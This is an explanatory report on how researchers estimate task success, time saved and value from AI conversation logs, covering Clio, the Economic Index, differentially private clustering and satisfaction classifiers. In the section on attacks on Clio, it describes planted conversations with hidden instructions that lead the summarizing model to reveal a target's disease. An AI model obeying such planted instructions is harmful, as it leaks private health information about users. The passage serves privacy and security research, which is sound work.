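# Inferring task value and success from AI conversation logs without ground truth

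## What a conversation log records and what it leaves out

A conversation log, or transcript, is the record of what a user and an AI assistant wrote in one session, with any timestamps and any actions the assistant took in other software. Companies that run assistants hold enormous numbers of these records. A log study samples them, usually using an AI model to read the sample, and estimates how often the assistant succeeds, how much time it saves, what the work is worth or how often it does harm.

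Two such studies came out on consecutive days in November 2026. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Logs are appealing partly because they cover whatever tasks people bring to the assistant. Experiments on AI and productivity have mostly kept to narrow domains such as software, writing and customer service, as Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) points out.

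Few people can do this work. A handful of companies hold the data, and public collections of conversations skew towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies for Anthropic Insights. In this system, Claude answers questions about sampled conversations, and researchers see only aggregated results.

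Nobody designed conversation logs to measure success or value. They record only part of a piece of work, and much of what researchers want to know happened before or after the conversation.

### What is in the record

A conversation log consists mainly of text, including the user's requests, the assistant's replies, and whatever the user pasted in. The service also collects other data automatically. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, drew on the hour of each conversation, the product and model used, the number of turns, and the number of tokens, which are the units of text that a model reads and writes (Anthropic, 2026). Timestamps alone can reveal patterns in what people ask for. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline,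 as on an average day in May.

Some services also let users rate an answer, and the log stores the rating with the message. A rating is the most direct record in a log of how the user judged the answer, but it comes only from users who chose to give one and reflects what they knew at the time.

When the assistant works as an agent, taking many steps by itself, the log may also include the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results of any tests. Such logs show more of what the assistant did but often contain less from the user. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in its chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session producing a blog post in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. A session with only one prompt has no user replies from which a researcher could infer satisfaction or doubt.

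Logs leave out nearly everything about what happened to the output, including whether it was right, whether anyone used it, and whether the user checked it or redid it. Some checking does appear in the logs. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the assistant to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. The other two thirds are harder to interpret, because a scientist who accepted the answer, one who verified it at the bench and one who gave up on it can all stop typing at the same point. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its 2025 estimates, which leave out time that people spend validating Claude's work elsewhere and do not follow a piece of work across several sessions.

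### The analyst's session

In a hypothetical but ordinary session, an analyst spends 15 minutes building a financial model with an assistant, says thanks and leaves. The log would support some conclusions and not others.

| Question | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| What did the analyst ask for? | The request, in the analyst's own words |
| What did the assistant produce? | The formulas and explanations it wrote, and the file if the service keeps files |
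| How long did it take? | 15 minutes between the first message and the last, with no sign of how much of that the analyst spent working |
| Was the analyst pleased? | A word of thanks, typed before anyone had used the model |
| Is the model right? | Any error visible on the page, but no check of the inputs against the firm's books |
| Did the analyst test it, fix it or rebuild it later? | Nothing |
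| Did a decision depend on it? | Nothing, unless the analyst happened to mention one |
| What would the analyst have done without the assistant? | Nothing, beyond a stray remark |

Two analysts could each build a model with an AI assistant and have identical transcripts but different outcomes. One might send the model to a client that afternoon and hear that the client is happy with it. The other might find a sign error that evening and rebuild the whole model by hand.

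Ground truth is a direct record of what a study is estimating, which researchers can use to check the estimate. For the analyst, it might be a timesheet covering the whole job or a reviewer's finding that the formulas are correct. Such records are sometimes available. Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates the length of tasks using tickets from JIRA, a program in which software teams list their jobs, because those tickets included the hours that developers had tracked. The test provides some evidence of how well Claude estimates the length of software jobs from tickets, but Anthropic says it has no real-world data to validate the estimates for conversations.

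In place of ground truth, most log studies rely on model-graded labels, which are an AI model's answers to fixed questions about a transcript, such as whether the task succeeded. For the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude the same questions about every conversation in its sample, which included a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and apps. Among other things, it asked how long a person would need without AI, how much of the decision-making the user had handed over, and whether Claude had completed the task. The report's success figure is therefore Claude's assessment of Claude's work. Replacing Claude with a neutral human expert would remove the worry about self-grading but leave a good part of the problem, since the expert would be reading the same transcripts.

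The outcome is what happened after the conversation, such as the client accepting the model or the analyst throwing it away. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same user and task without the AI. Somebody could find out the outcome, but nobody can observe the counterfactual because it did not happen.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Pick a quantity Y, say the hours of the analyst's own time between starting the job and having a model fit to use. Write Y1 for the value Y takes if the analyst has the AI and Y0 for the value it takes if the analyst does not. The effect of the AI on this analyst and this job is

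Y1 − Y0

and, with Y measured in hours, a negative number means that the AI saved time. The analyst did the job once, with the AI, so Y0 is missing. Y1 is partly missing too. It splits into the time inside the session, which the log covers, and the time spent afterwards on checking and repair, which it does not.

The same log can fit very different effects, depending on what it leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst spends 45 minutes checking the model after the 15-minute session, so Y1 is one hour. If building the model from scratch would have taken three hours, the effect is 1 − 3 = −2, a saving of two hours. If the analyst could have adapted last quarter's spreadsheet in 40 minutes, using the AI added 20 minutes. If the analyst would not have built a model without an assistant, Y0 is zero hours and no model, and hours are the wrong unit for the comparison.

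Researchers are seldom interested in the effect on one analyst, and average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. In a randomized field trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the average of Y0 (the outcome without AI) in the group without it can be used to estimate the unobserved average of Y0 in the group with it. A log has no such comparison group, because everyone in it used the AI. A log study therefore has to get Y0 from another source, usually a model's guess.

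An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including for which people and tasks. Anthropic asked Claude how many hours "a competent professional" would need for the work in each transcript, assuming they already had the skills, background information and tools. That question is sensible, but it concerns an imagined professional, not the analyst who was typing. A trainee might need three times as long as the professional, and the analyst with the old spreadsheet might need much less. The estimand also depends on what an average covers. The mean of Y1 − Y0 over the sessions in a log can differ from the mean over all the financial analysts in a country, so a good estimate of the first can be a poor estimate of the second.

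### O*NET, the catalogue of tasks

To draw conclusions about kinds of work, researchers need a common list of categories for sorting conversations. Anthropic uses O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes each occupation by its tasks and the knowledge and skills it requires. Its main source is a continuing survey of workers, supplemented in some cases by occupational experts. O*NET staff also draw on employers' job postings, web research and machine learning. The current release, version 31.0, holds 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles.

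The financial analyst page on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 26 tasks. Most, such as advising clients on capitalization or training junior staff, have little to do with the analyst's session. But one begins "Employ financial models to develop solutions to financial problems", and a model reading the transcript would probably choose it. The page also gives the occupation's median wage, which was $49.40 an hour in 2025. Matching a conversation to a task therefore links it to an occupation and an hourly wage.

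Matching a session to a task statement categorizes the work but doesn't show how much work was involved. Anthropic observes that a financial model can take an afternoon or a few weeks. Both fall under the same statement, which is one reason the company also began asking Claude for time estimates. The match doesn't establish who the user is, either. The person building the financial model might be an analyst, a student, or a bakery owner who wants a loan. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026 and linked their answers to their usage, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were apparently using Claude for work typical of other occupations.

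### The same problem in web search

Search engine developers faced a similar problem two decades ago. They had vast logs of what people typed and clicked, but no record of whether people had found what they needed. The natural approach was to treat each click as a sign that the page was relevant.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested in the laboratory whether clicks on search results indicate relevance, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They gave students ten questions to answer with Google, tracked their eye movements, and had separate judges rank the results by how promising they looked. For some students, they secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the order of the whole page. Clicks did carry information about relevance, but they were biased in two ways. First, students trusted the ranking. When the top two results were swapped and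 the judges preferred the one in second place, 10 searches ended in a click on the first result alone and 7 in a click on the second alone. These numbers are small, but the pattern also held in the normal order. Second, students clicked on worse results when the page as a whole was worse.

The remedy was to treat a click as a relative preference rather than an absolute verdict. If a user skipped the second result and clicked the third, Joachims and colleagues inferred only that the user preferred the third to the second. These inferences agreed with the judges about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. This good result depended on the log showing what the user had passed over. A chat user typically sees one answer at a time, so the log contains no rejected alternative to compare with the answer the analyst gave thanks for.

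The absence of further activity after a search is as ambiguous as a click. Search companies had generally counted a search as a failure when the user neither clicked nor searched again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that many of these users had read the answer on the results page, such as an exchange rate or a taxi firm's phone number, and left satisfied. They called this good abandonment. In a sample of 3,600 abandoned Google queries from three countries, they judged that the share of possible good abandonment ranged from 19% for Japanese searches on PCs to 55% for American searches on phones.

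Those percentages are upper bounds. The log didn't show what users wanted or whether they got it, so Li and colleagues judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query. Their judgments could also be wrong. One of them, watching a basketball game, searched for "iupui" on a phone, learned from the results page which university the letters stood for, and put the phone away satisfied. They would have classed that query as a search for a homepage, so it would not have counted as a candidate for good abandonment. They thought the ideal way to find out what users wanted and whether they got it would be a large diary study in which real users reported on their own searches. Seven years later, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, still described predicting good abandonment as a hard problem.

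Success seems harder to infer from an assistant's logs than from a search engine's. Someone looking up an exchange rate is done once they read it, and a researcher can check whether the page displayed one. But when an analyst builds a model with an assistant, the session ends before the model has been useful to anyone.

### Four quantities and three biases

Success is whether the user got what they set out to get. Time saved is the hours a task would have taken without the AI minus the hours it took with it, including those spent outside the session. Value is what the work is worth to a person or firm, compared with what they would have had otherwise. Harm is damage to the user or anyone else that the assistant's answers cause or make easier.

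Label error occurs when the model grading a transcript answers a question about it incorrectly. Selection occurs when the users and tasks in a log differ from those the conclusion is about, for example when people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. Missing outcomes are results that nobody recorded with the conversation, such as the sign error the analyst found that evening.

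## How private conversations are turned into statistics

Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find out what people do with Claude by having Claude itself read their conversations. In the *Clio* paper, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons not to pay staff to read a sample instead: users share personal and business secrets with Claude, some of the material would distress reviewers, and people send millions of messages a day.

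According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to raw conversations when they run Clio for research. The company's safety teams use a different version of Clio, and a few authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

### From transcript to count

A run starts with a random sample, which researchers can draw in two ways. For their general survey of usage, Tamkin and colleagues sampled a million conversations directly, so each had the same chance of selection. For a comparison of languages, they sampled Claude's replies and kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation. This second method favors long conversations. If the sample is a small fraction of all traffic, a conversation with 20 replies is nearly 20 times as likely to be selected as one with a single reply. It also cuts the transcript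 off at the sampled reply, so Claude may read a conversation without its ending.

Records of business use often contain even less of a conversation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) included a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Each record held one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

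Anthropic calls each question the system answers about a sampled conversation a facet. A program can answer a few of these without a model, such as how many turns the conversation has. The system tallies numeric and multiple-choice answers. For open-ended facets, Claude writes at most two sentences and is told to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. For the analyst who spent 15 minutes on a financial model, the answer to a question about the task might be "The task is to build a spreadsheet that projects a company's revenue and costs." The later steps use that sentence instead of the transcript.

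Next, an embedding model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k groups, or clusters. Write eᵢ for the embedding of answer i and cⱼ for the center of cluster j. The algorithm looks for centers that make

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖²

as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared distances between each answer and its nearest center. The algorithm begins with provisional centers, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its answers, and repeats these steps until the clusters settle.

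Somebody has to choose k, the number of clusters, and there is no correct value. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as lying on a continuum, without clean gaps between types. The analyst's session, for example, could reasonably fall into a cluster about spreadsheets or one about corporate finance. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people who coordinate abuse keep their activity below the level that would form a visible cluster.

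A larger Claude model writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, with thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

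The system releases only descriptions and counts. It first removes small groups, and another model removes descriptions that appear to contain private information. For the January 2026 Economic Index, each cell, such as a country or one task within a country, had to include at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Clusters of user requests had to include at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts, because their free-text descriptions could reveal more.

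### How well it recovers topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested the pipeline partly by hand. They compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and half had triggered Anthropic's safety filters. Accuracy was slightly lower for the random half, at 93%. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary omitted some requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

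The researchers also tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they knew. They chose 20 broad categories, and Claude generated subcategories and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of conversations in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered harmful topics.

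This is good evidence that the system can recover broad topics when the topics are clear. The test was easier than real use because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a category, while real users move between topics, and because the researchers supplied the broad categories for the final step. When Clio generated its own, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

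The tests covered only topics, apart from a check on ratings of how concerning a conversation was. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite these accuracy figures for facets that judge Claude's behavior or the user's emotional state. A system can correctly recognize that the analyst wanted a financial model and still misjudge whether the model was any good.

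### Fixed labels and formal guarantees

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers wrote the categories in advance instead of discovering them in the data. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), an automated filter first removes personal information. Five classifiers based on language models then choose labels from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 entries. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

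Fixed labels suit studies that measure how common something is, because a category such as "writing" can keep the same definition from month to month, whereas a cluster exists only within the run that produced it. But a classifier cannot identify a use that nobody listed. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio largely to find such uses, including networks of accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually.

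Both companies rely on safeguards that usually work but come with no mathematical guarantee. Google's researchers have built a system that has one. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy, a standard under which adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, M the procedure that produces the published output, and E any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

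Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, including a conversation can raise the probability of any output by at most about 4%. If ε is 2, the probability can rise more than sevenfold. A nonzero δ allows a small departure from the limit.

Urania meets this standard by adding random noise at each step that could reveal information about individual conversations. Its version of k-means releases approximate cluster centers. Urania then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a preset list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone. This model isn't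 given the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them even if it fails to follow its instructions.

The privacy guarantee removed a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public conversations and compared its topics with those found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. Urania found 72% of the copy's topics with the weakest privacy setting and 8% with the strongest, by which point the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. Yet a language model comparing individual summaries chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. The remaining summaries were easy to read, but a study of how people use AI also needs the topics that disappeared. The guarantee is also limited because it covers one conversation at a time, and many users have hundreds.

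Larger samples help, since the noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the total. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini assistant to make or edit images. They kept the total privacy budget at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 clusters, after dropping any with fewer than 50 conversations. However, they covered only five kinds of image use and excluded conversations too vague to classify. *SHIP* (2026) proposes another method and uses as a baseline Urania, which it describes as a differentially private version of Clio.

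### An attack on Clio

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A Claude model scored the texts, having earlier classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio. They built a local copy of the system, filled it with public conversations, and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and some symptoms, and wants to learn the disease. The copy discards clusters of fewer than 50 chats, so the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's chat closely enough to be grouped with it. The planted chats contain hidden instructions to name the disease in the cluster's description. If the target's chat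 joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes the description.

The paper's headline result, that the attack can extract the disease from up to 65% of chats, came from using Qwen models in place of Claude. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack revealed the disease for 26% of targets in a set of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. The 2% was two people out of 100, and the attacker's answer was right for both. The automated privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The check's stated reason was that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone, which is true of each detail alone but not necessarily of the combination.

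Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it, and the study's random sample would then have to include them from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. The attack's falling success rate supports Anthropic's view that ordinary users face a small risk in large samples, though not a claim that the risk is zero. The failure of the automated check suggests that Clio's layers of protection are less independent than they look.

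### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Until 2026, Anthropic staff chose the questions for Anthropic Insights. In February of that year, the company began a pilot with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Stanford lab studied how people collaborate with Claude, the Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save.

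Each group wrote its own facets, and Anthropic's researchers helped phrase them in a form the system could run. The groups then tested the facets on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where they could compare the labels with the text. After a final chance to revise and a review by Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford got results from the Claude.ai chat service and METR got results from Claude Code, but none of the groups saw the raw conversations.

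Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing it to the researchers. Anthropic reports that its staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, in part to avoid publicizing ways around Claude's safeguards. They told the researchers which clusters they had changed and why. The researchers then had about 60 days to write up their results. By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy, and it had no right to block an embarrassing finding. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method.

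This is more independence than outsiders usually get with a company's data, but it has limits. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and had the final say on which results to share. It has since published the same aggregate data the groups received, so others can at least check the groups' analyses.

Anthropic also gave the cluster descriptions to specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, who had two weeks to try to identify users or otherwise defeat the protections. They identified nobody. Their only finding was that a description could repeat distinctive phrases from a widely used software tool, which let them link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because the link exposed no person or organization, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.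 Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who have inside knowledge of a study and plant conversations.

### What privacy costs measurement

The protections also make mistakes harder to find. If Claude misunderstands a question, it still produces clusters with plausible names, and nobody can open a conversation to check whether a label fits. Researchers at Anthropic deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The pilot groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

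Rehearsing the questions on WildChat only partly prepared them for Claude traffic. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that did well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. One of Oxford's facets did so badly that Anthropic removed it from the results, and the company could say only that it "strongly suspected" a badly phrased prompt. The problem was noticed because the descriptions looked wrong, so an error that produced believable descriptions would probably have been missed. Questions that force Claude to find a fault in every conversation are a known source of such errors.

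Minimum group sizes remove rare uses from the statistics. In a sample of a million conversations, a cluster needs at least 500, so a request that 400 people made once each would be dropped or merged into another cluster, however important it was to them. Raising the minimums after the Imperial audit will make this worse.

Rare uses can matter a great deal in total. Appel and colleagues estimated that AI might add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade, counting only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. They chose the cutoff of 200 because it reproduced their earlier estimate from 100,000 conversations. The privacy rule indirectly affected the new forecast, because the earlier estimate had excluded tasks that fell below the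 privacy minimum of 15 appearances.

Clustering also makes counts less reliable. Each conversation goes into a single cluster for each open-ended facet, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. If the analyst had also asked for help with a cover letter, one of the two requests would probably not have been counted. Small differences in how Claude words its answers can also split one activity across several clusters. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that seems to have grown since the last report may just have different boundaries. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common something is with multiple-choice facets and to use clusters to learn what each category contains.

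Anthropic's response to complaints about this process is that the realistic alternative is much less data. Users could reasonably object to outsiders reading their conversations, and companies could reasonably decline to share them. Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on one of them, WildChat, they found that a large share of the conversations were requests for image-generator prompts.

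The reply is a persuasive defense of aggregation, but it is compatible with checking some labels against transcripts. Some users agree to let staff read their conversations when they send feedback. Appel and colleagues used a small set of these transcripts to compare Claude's answers with a human researcher's, and they revised or dropped the facets that did poorly. People who send feedback are not typical users, as they acknowledge, so a facet that works on these conversations could still fail on others.

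## What counts as a successful conversation

Someone has to define success before a model can grade conversations for it. Researchers have chosen different definitions, so two published success rates may not measure the same thing.

The analyst who spent 15 minutes on a financial model could have succeeded in four senses. The analyst typed a word of thanks and so seemed satisfied. A language model reading the transcript might judge the session a success because the analyst got what they set out to get. The success is verified if the session also contains hard evidence, such as a test that the formulas passed or the analyst's confirmation that the figures match the firm's books. The outcome comes later, and it is good if the financial model proves correct and the client can rely on it.

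A conversation can meet one of these criteria and fail the next. The analyst might thank the assistant for a financial model that covers the wrong quarter, which a grader comparing the file with the request would mark as a failure. A grader might rightly judge the model complete even though nobody tested it during the session. The formulas might pass every test, but the client still gets a wrong forecast because the analyst pasted in year-old revenue figures. Conversely, an analyst who complains throughout a session can leave with a model that the firm uses for years.

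### Satisfaction inferred from wording

Since only some users rate answers, researchers also try to infer satisfaction from what people write. Including the user's next message makes this more accurate. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that saw only the conversation and the chatbot's latest reply detected satisfaction with about 75% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users. Adding the next message raised this to about 95%. The gain was smaller on a second dataset, where users did not have to write feedback after a bad reply. The classifier was not trained on that data, but its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, still rose from 65 to 71.

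The SPUR method (Lin et al., 2024) made such inferences easier to inspect. A language model reads conversations that users have rated, lists the apparent reasons for their satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and condenses them into a rubric for scoring new conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) has a rubric of this kind, in which signs of satisfaction include users thanking the assistant, showing that they have learned something, and following its suggestions.

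To check GPT-4's use of the rubric, four expert annotators labeled more than 500 utterances from 50 conversations. GPT-4 detected signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but its precision and recall were both around 73%. The annotators disagreed with about a quarter of its satisfaction labels, and it missed about a quarter of the utterances they labeled as satisfied. These figures imply that only about 15% of the utterances showed any sign of satisfaction, which is why the accuracy could be so high.

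Later work allows for more uncertainty. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) infers developers' satisfaction with a coding assistant from their next prompt. "Thanks!" or a smooth move to the next step counts as satisfied, and a complaint counts as unsatisfied. If the developer only pastes in a new error message or changes the subject, the label is "cannot judge".

Some definitions still combine the user's mood with the quality of the answer. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which proposed a successor to SPUR, includes a prompt for classifying users with GPT-3.5 as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. A user is satisfied if "The assistant's answer meets the user's needs and the user feels satisfied," and dissatisfied if their needs are unmet and they feel dissatisfied. A user who is happy with an answer that doesn't meet their needs fits neither definition and would have to be classified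 as neutral, the same label given to users who only say hello.

OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, also measured interaction quality. In a passage quoted by National Review, they report that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, scored higher than other messages both on a classifier of user satisfaction and in direct user feedback. This agreement supports the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the answers were better, because both measures depend on what the user noticed. For example, a user may never learn that an answer about a medieval trade route was wrong, though they may find out within a minute that code doesn't run.

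*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of estimating satisfaction with users' own ratings. Ninety people planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study in Chinese and rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5. The scores from a SPUR-style evaluator correlated with these ratings at only 0.13. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this evaluator, because the researchers had to convert its yes-or-no labels into scores of 4 and 3. But a general-purpose model that gave scores directly reached only 0.19.

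Information about the user helped more. An evaluator given a summary of each person's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36, and looking up how the same person had scored a similar earlier reply reached 0.33. A satisfaction score therefore partly reflects how generous the rater is. Averaging over many users can even out these differences, but not if the groups being compared have different standards.

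### Microsoft's completion measure

A model can also judge whether the assistant did the task, regardless of the user's mood. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Working with AI*, using about 100,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They gave each conversation to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to summarize the user's main task, explain in one sentence whether the chatbot completed it, and label the task not complete, partially complete or complete. Only "complete" counted as success, so an answer that got the analyst most of the way to a working financial model would count the same as a refusal.

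To test the measure, they used a separate sample of about 100,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They sorted both samples into O*NET's intermediate work activities, a set of 332 categories that apply across occupations. For each activity, they calculated the share of conversations that the model labeled complete and the share of rated conversations that got a thumbs up. Across activities, the correlation between the two shares was above 0.75.

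This is good evidence that the classifier can tell which kinds of work go well. Copilot did poorly at generating images and analyzing data, for example, and users' ratings showed the same pattern. But a correlation between averages can hide errors in individual conversations. If users and the classifier both rate image requests low and writing requests high, the correlation will be strong even if the classifier identifies failed writing requests no better than chance.

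Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked at individual conversations and found much weaker agreement. Two people labeled a sample from WildChat for task completion. They agreed with each other on 62% of it. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of conversations by chance.

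The classifier agreed with one annotator on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%. Those figures understate its performance on typical conversations, because the sample did not reflect how often each label occurs. After reweighting, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated agreement of 72% and 81%.

The disagreement between the two people is a bigger problem for defining success than the classifier's errors. A better model could reduce those errors, but it could not settle what "complete" means when careful readers disagree. Many of the conversations the classifier labeled incomplete contained no concrete task. In some, the user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a proxy for how concrete a task is. A rise in the completion rate might mean that the assistant improved, or that people started making more specific requests.

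Completion also depends on how much the user asked for. Someone building a financial model might ask for a single formula and get it, which completes the conversation but leaves most of the model to build. Tomlinson and colleagues had a model separately estimate how much of a work activity Copilot showed it could help with. This estimate correlated only modestly with completion, at 0.45 when they classified conversations by the user's goal and 0.22 when they classified them by what the assistant did.

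### Success in the Economic Index

For the January 2026 Economic Index, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% of records from the API. Appel and colleagues also compared two clusters of Claude.ai requests. Claude judged 78% of requests for help with personal life management successful (about 26,000 conversations), against 61% of those for developing and debugging software (about 148,000). These clusters don't cover all personal use or all programming.

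Harder tasks probably explain some of the difference between the clusters. Claude estimated that a professional would need 3.3 hours for the average software request without AI and 1.8 hours for the average personal one. The two kinds of work also fail differently. Broken code often produces an error message that the user pastes into the conversation, where Claude can see it, while a bad household budget may not cause trouble until the end of the month. Judged success may therefore overstate actual success on tasks whose failures take longer to appear.

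Appel and colleagues checked the success question on their small set of feedback transcripts and, for API records, on internal and synthetic data. A simple question about success matched human ratings better than a detailed one did, perhaps because a detailed question can require a grader to weigh things that the transcript doesn't show. They consider their measures directionally accurate, not exact, so it is reasonable to say that Claude did better in one cluster than the other, but 67% is not a precise estimate of how often people got what they wanted.

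The comparison between Claude.ai and the API needs more care, because each API record covers only a single exchange. Appel and colleagues suggest that the success rate may be higher on Claude.ai because users there can clarify and correct course. If an assistant had a 49% chance of getting a request right on each independent try, it would succeed within two tries 74% of the time (1 − 0.51² = 0.74). Its success rate could therefore be 49% per exchange and well above 67% per conversation.

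Two other differences could contribute. When an API record comes from mid-session, Claude may be grading a response without knowing the original goal. Computer and mathematical work also makes up 52% of API records but 36% of Claude.ai conversations, though this difference alone explains little. If all such work on both platforms had the software cluster's 61% success rate, and everything else succeeded as often as it does on Claude.ai, the API's rate would be about 65.5%, only 1.5 points below Claude.ai's.

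### Hard evidence in coding sessions

Coding agent logs contain more evidence of success than chat logs, because they record whether tests passed and whether anyone saved the code to the project. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses this evidence to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude first read each full transcript and decided whether the person had succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal. The success rates exclude sessions with no clear goal, about 7.7% of the total, so that a bare "Hi" isn't counted as an unfinished task.

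Claude then rated the evidence of success on a scale that ran up to 5, for "multiple hard signals". It looked for passing tests, explicit affirmation from the user, and commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (changes proposed to the project's other developers) that matched the work. A session counted as a verified success if Claude had judged it successful and it contained at least one hard signal. Together, these two requirements exclude some misleading cases, such as a session in which the tests pass but the agent has built the wrong feature.

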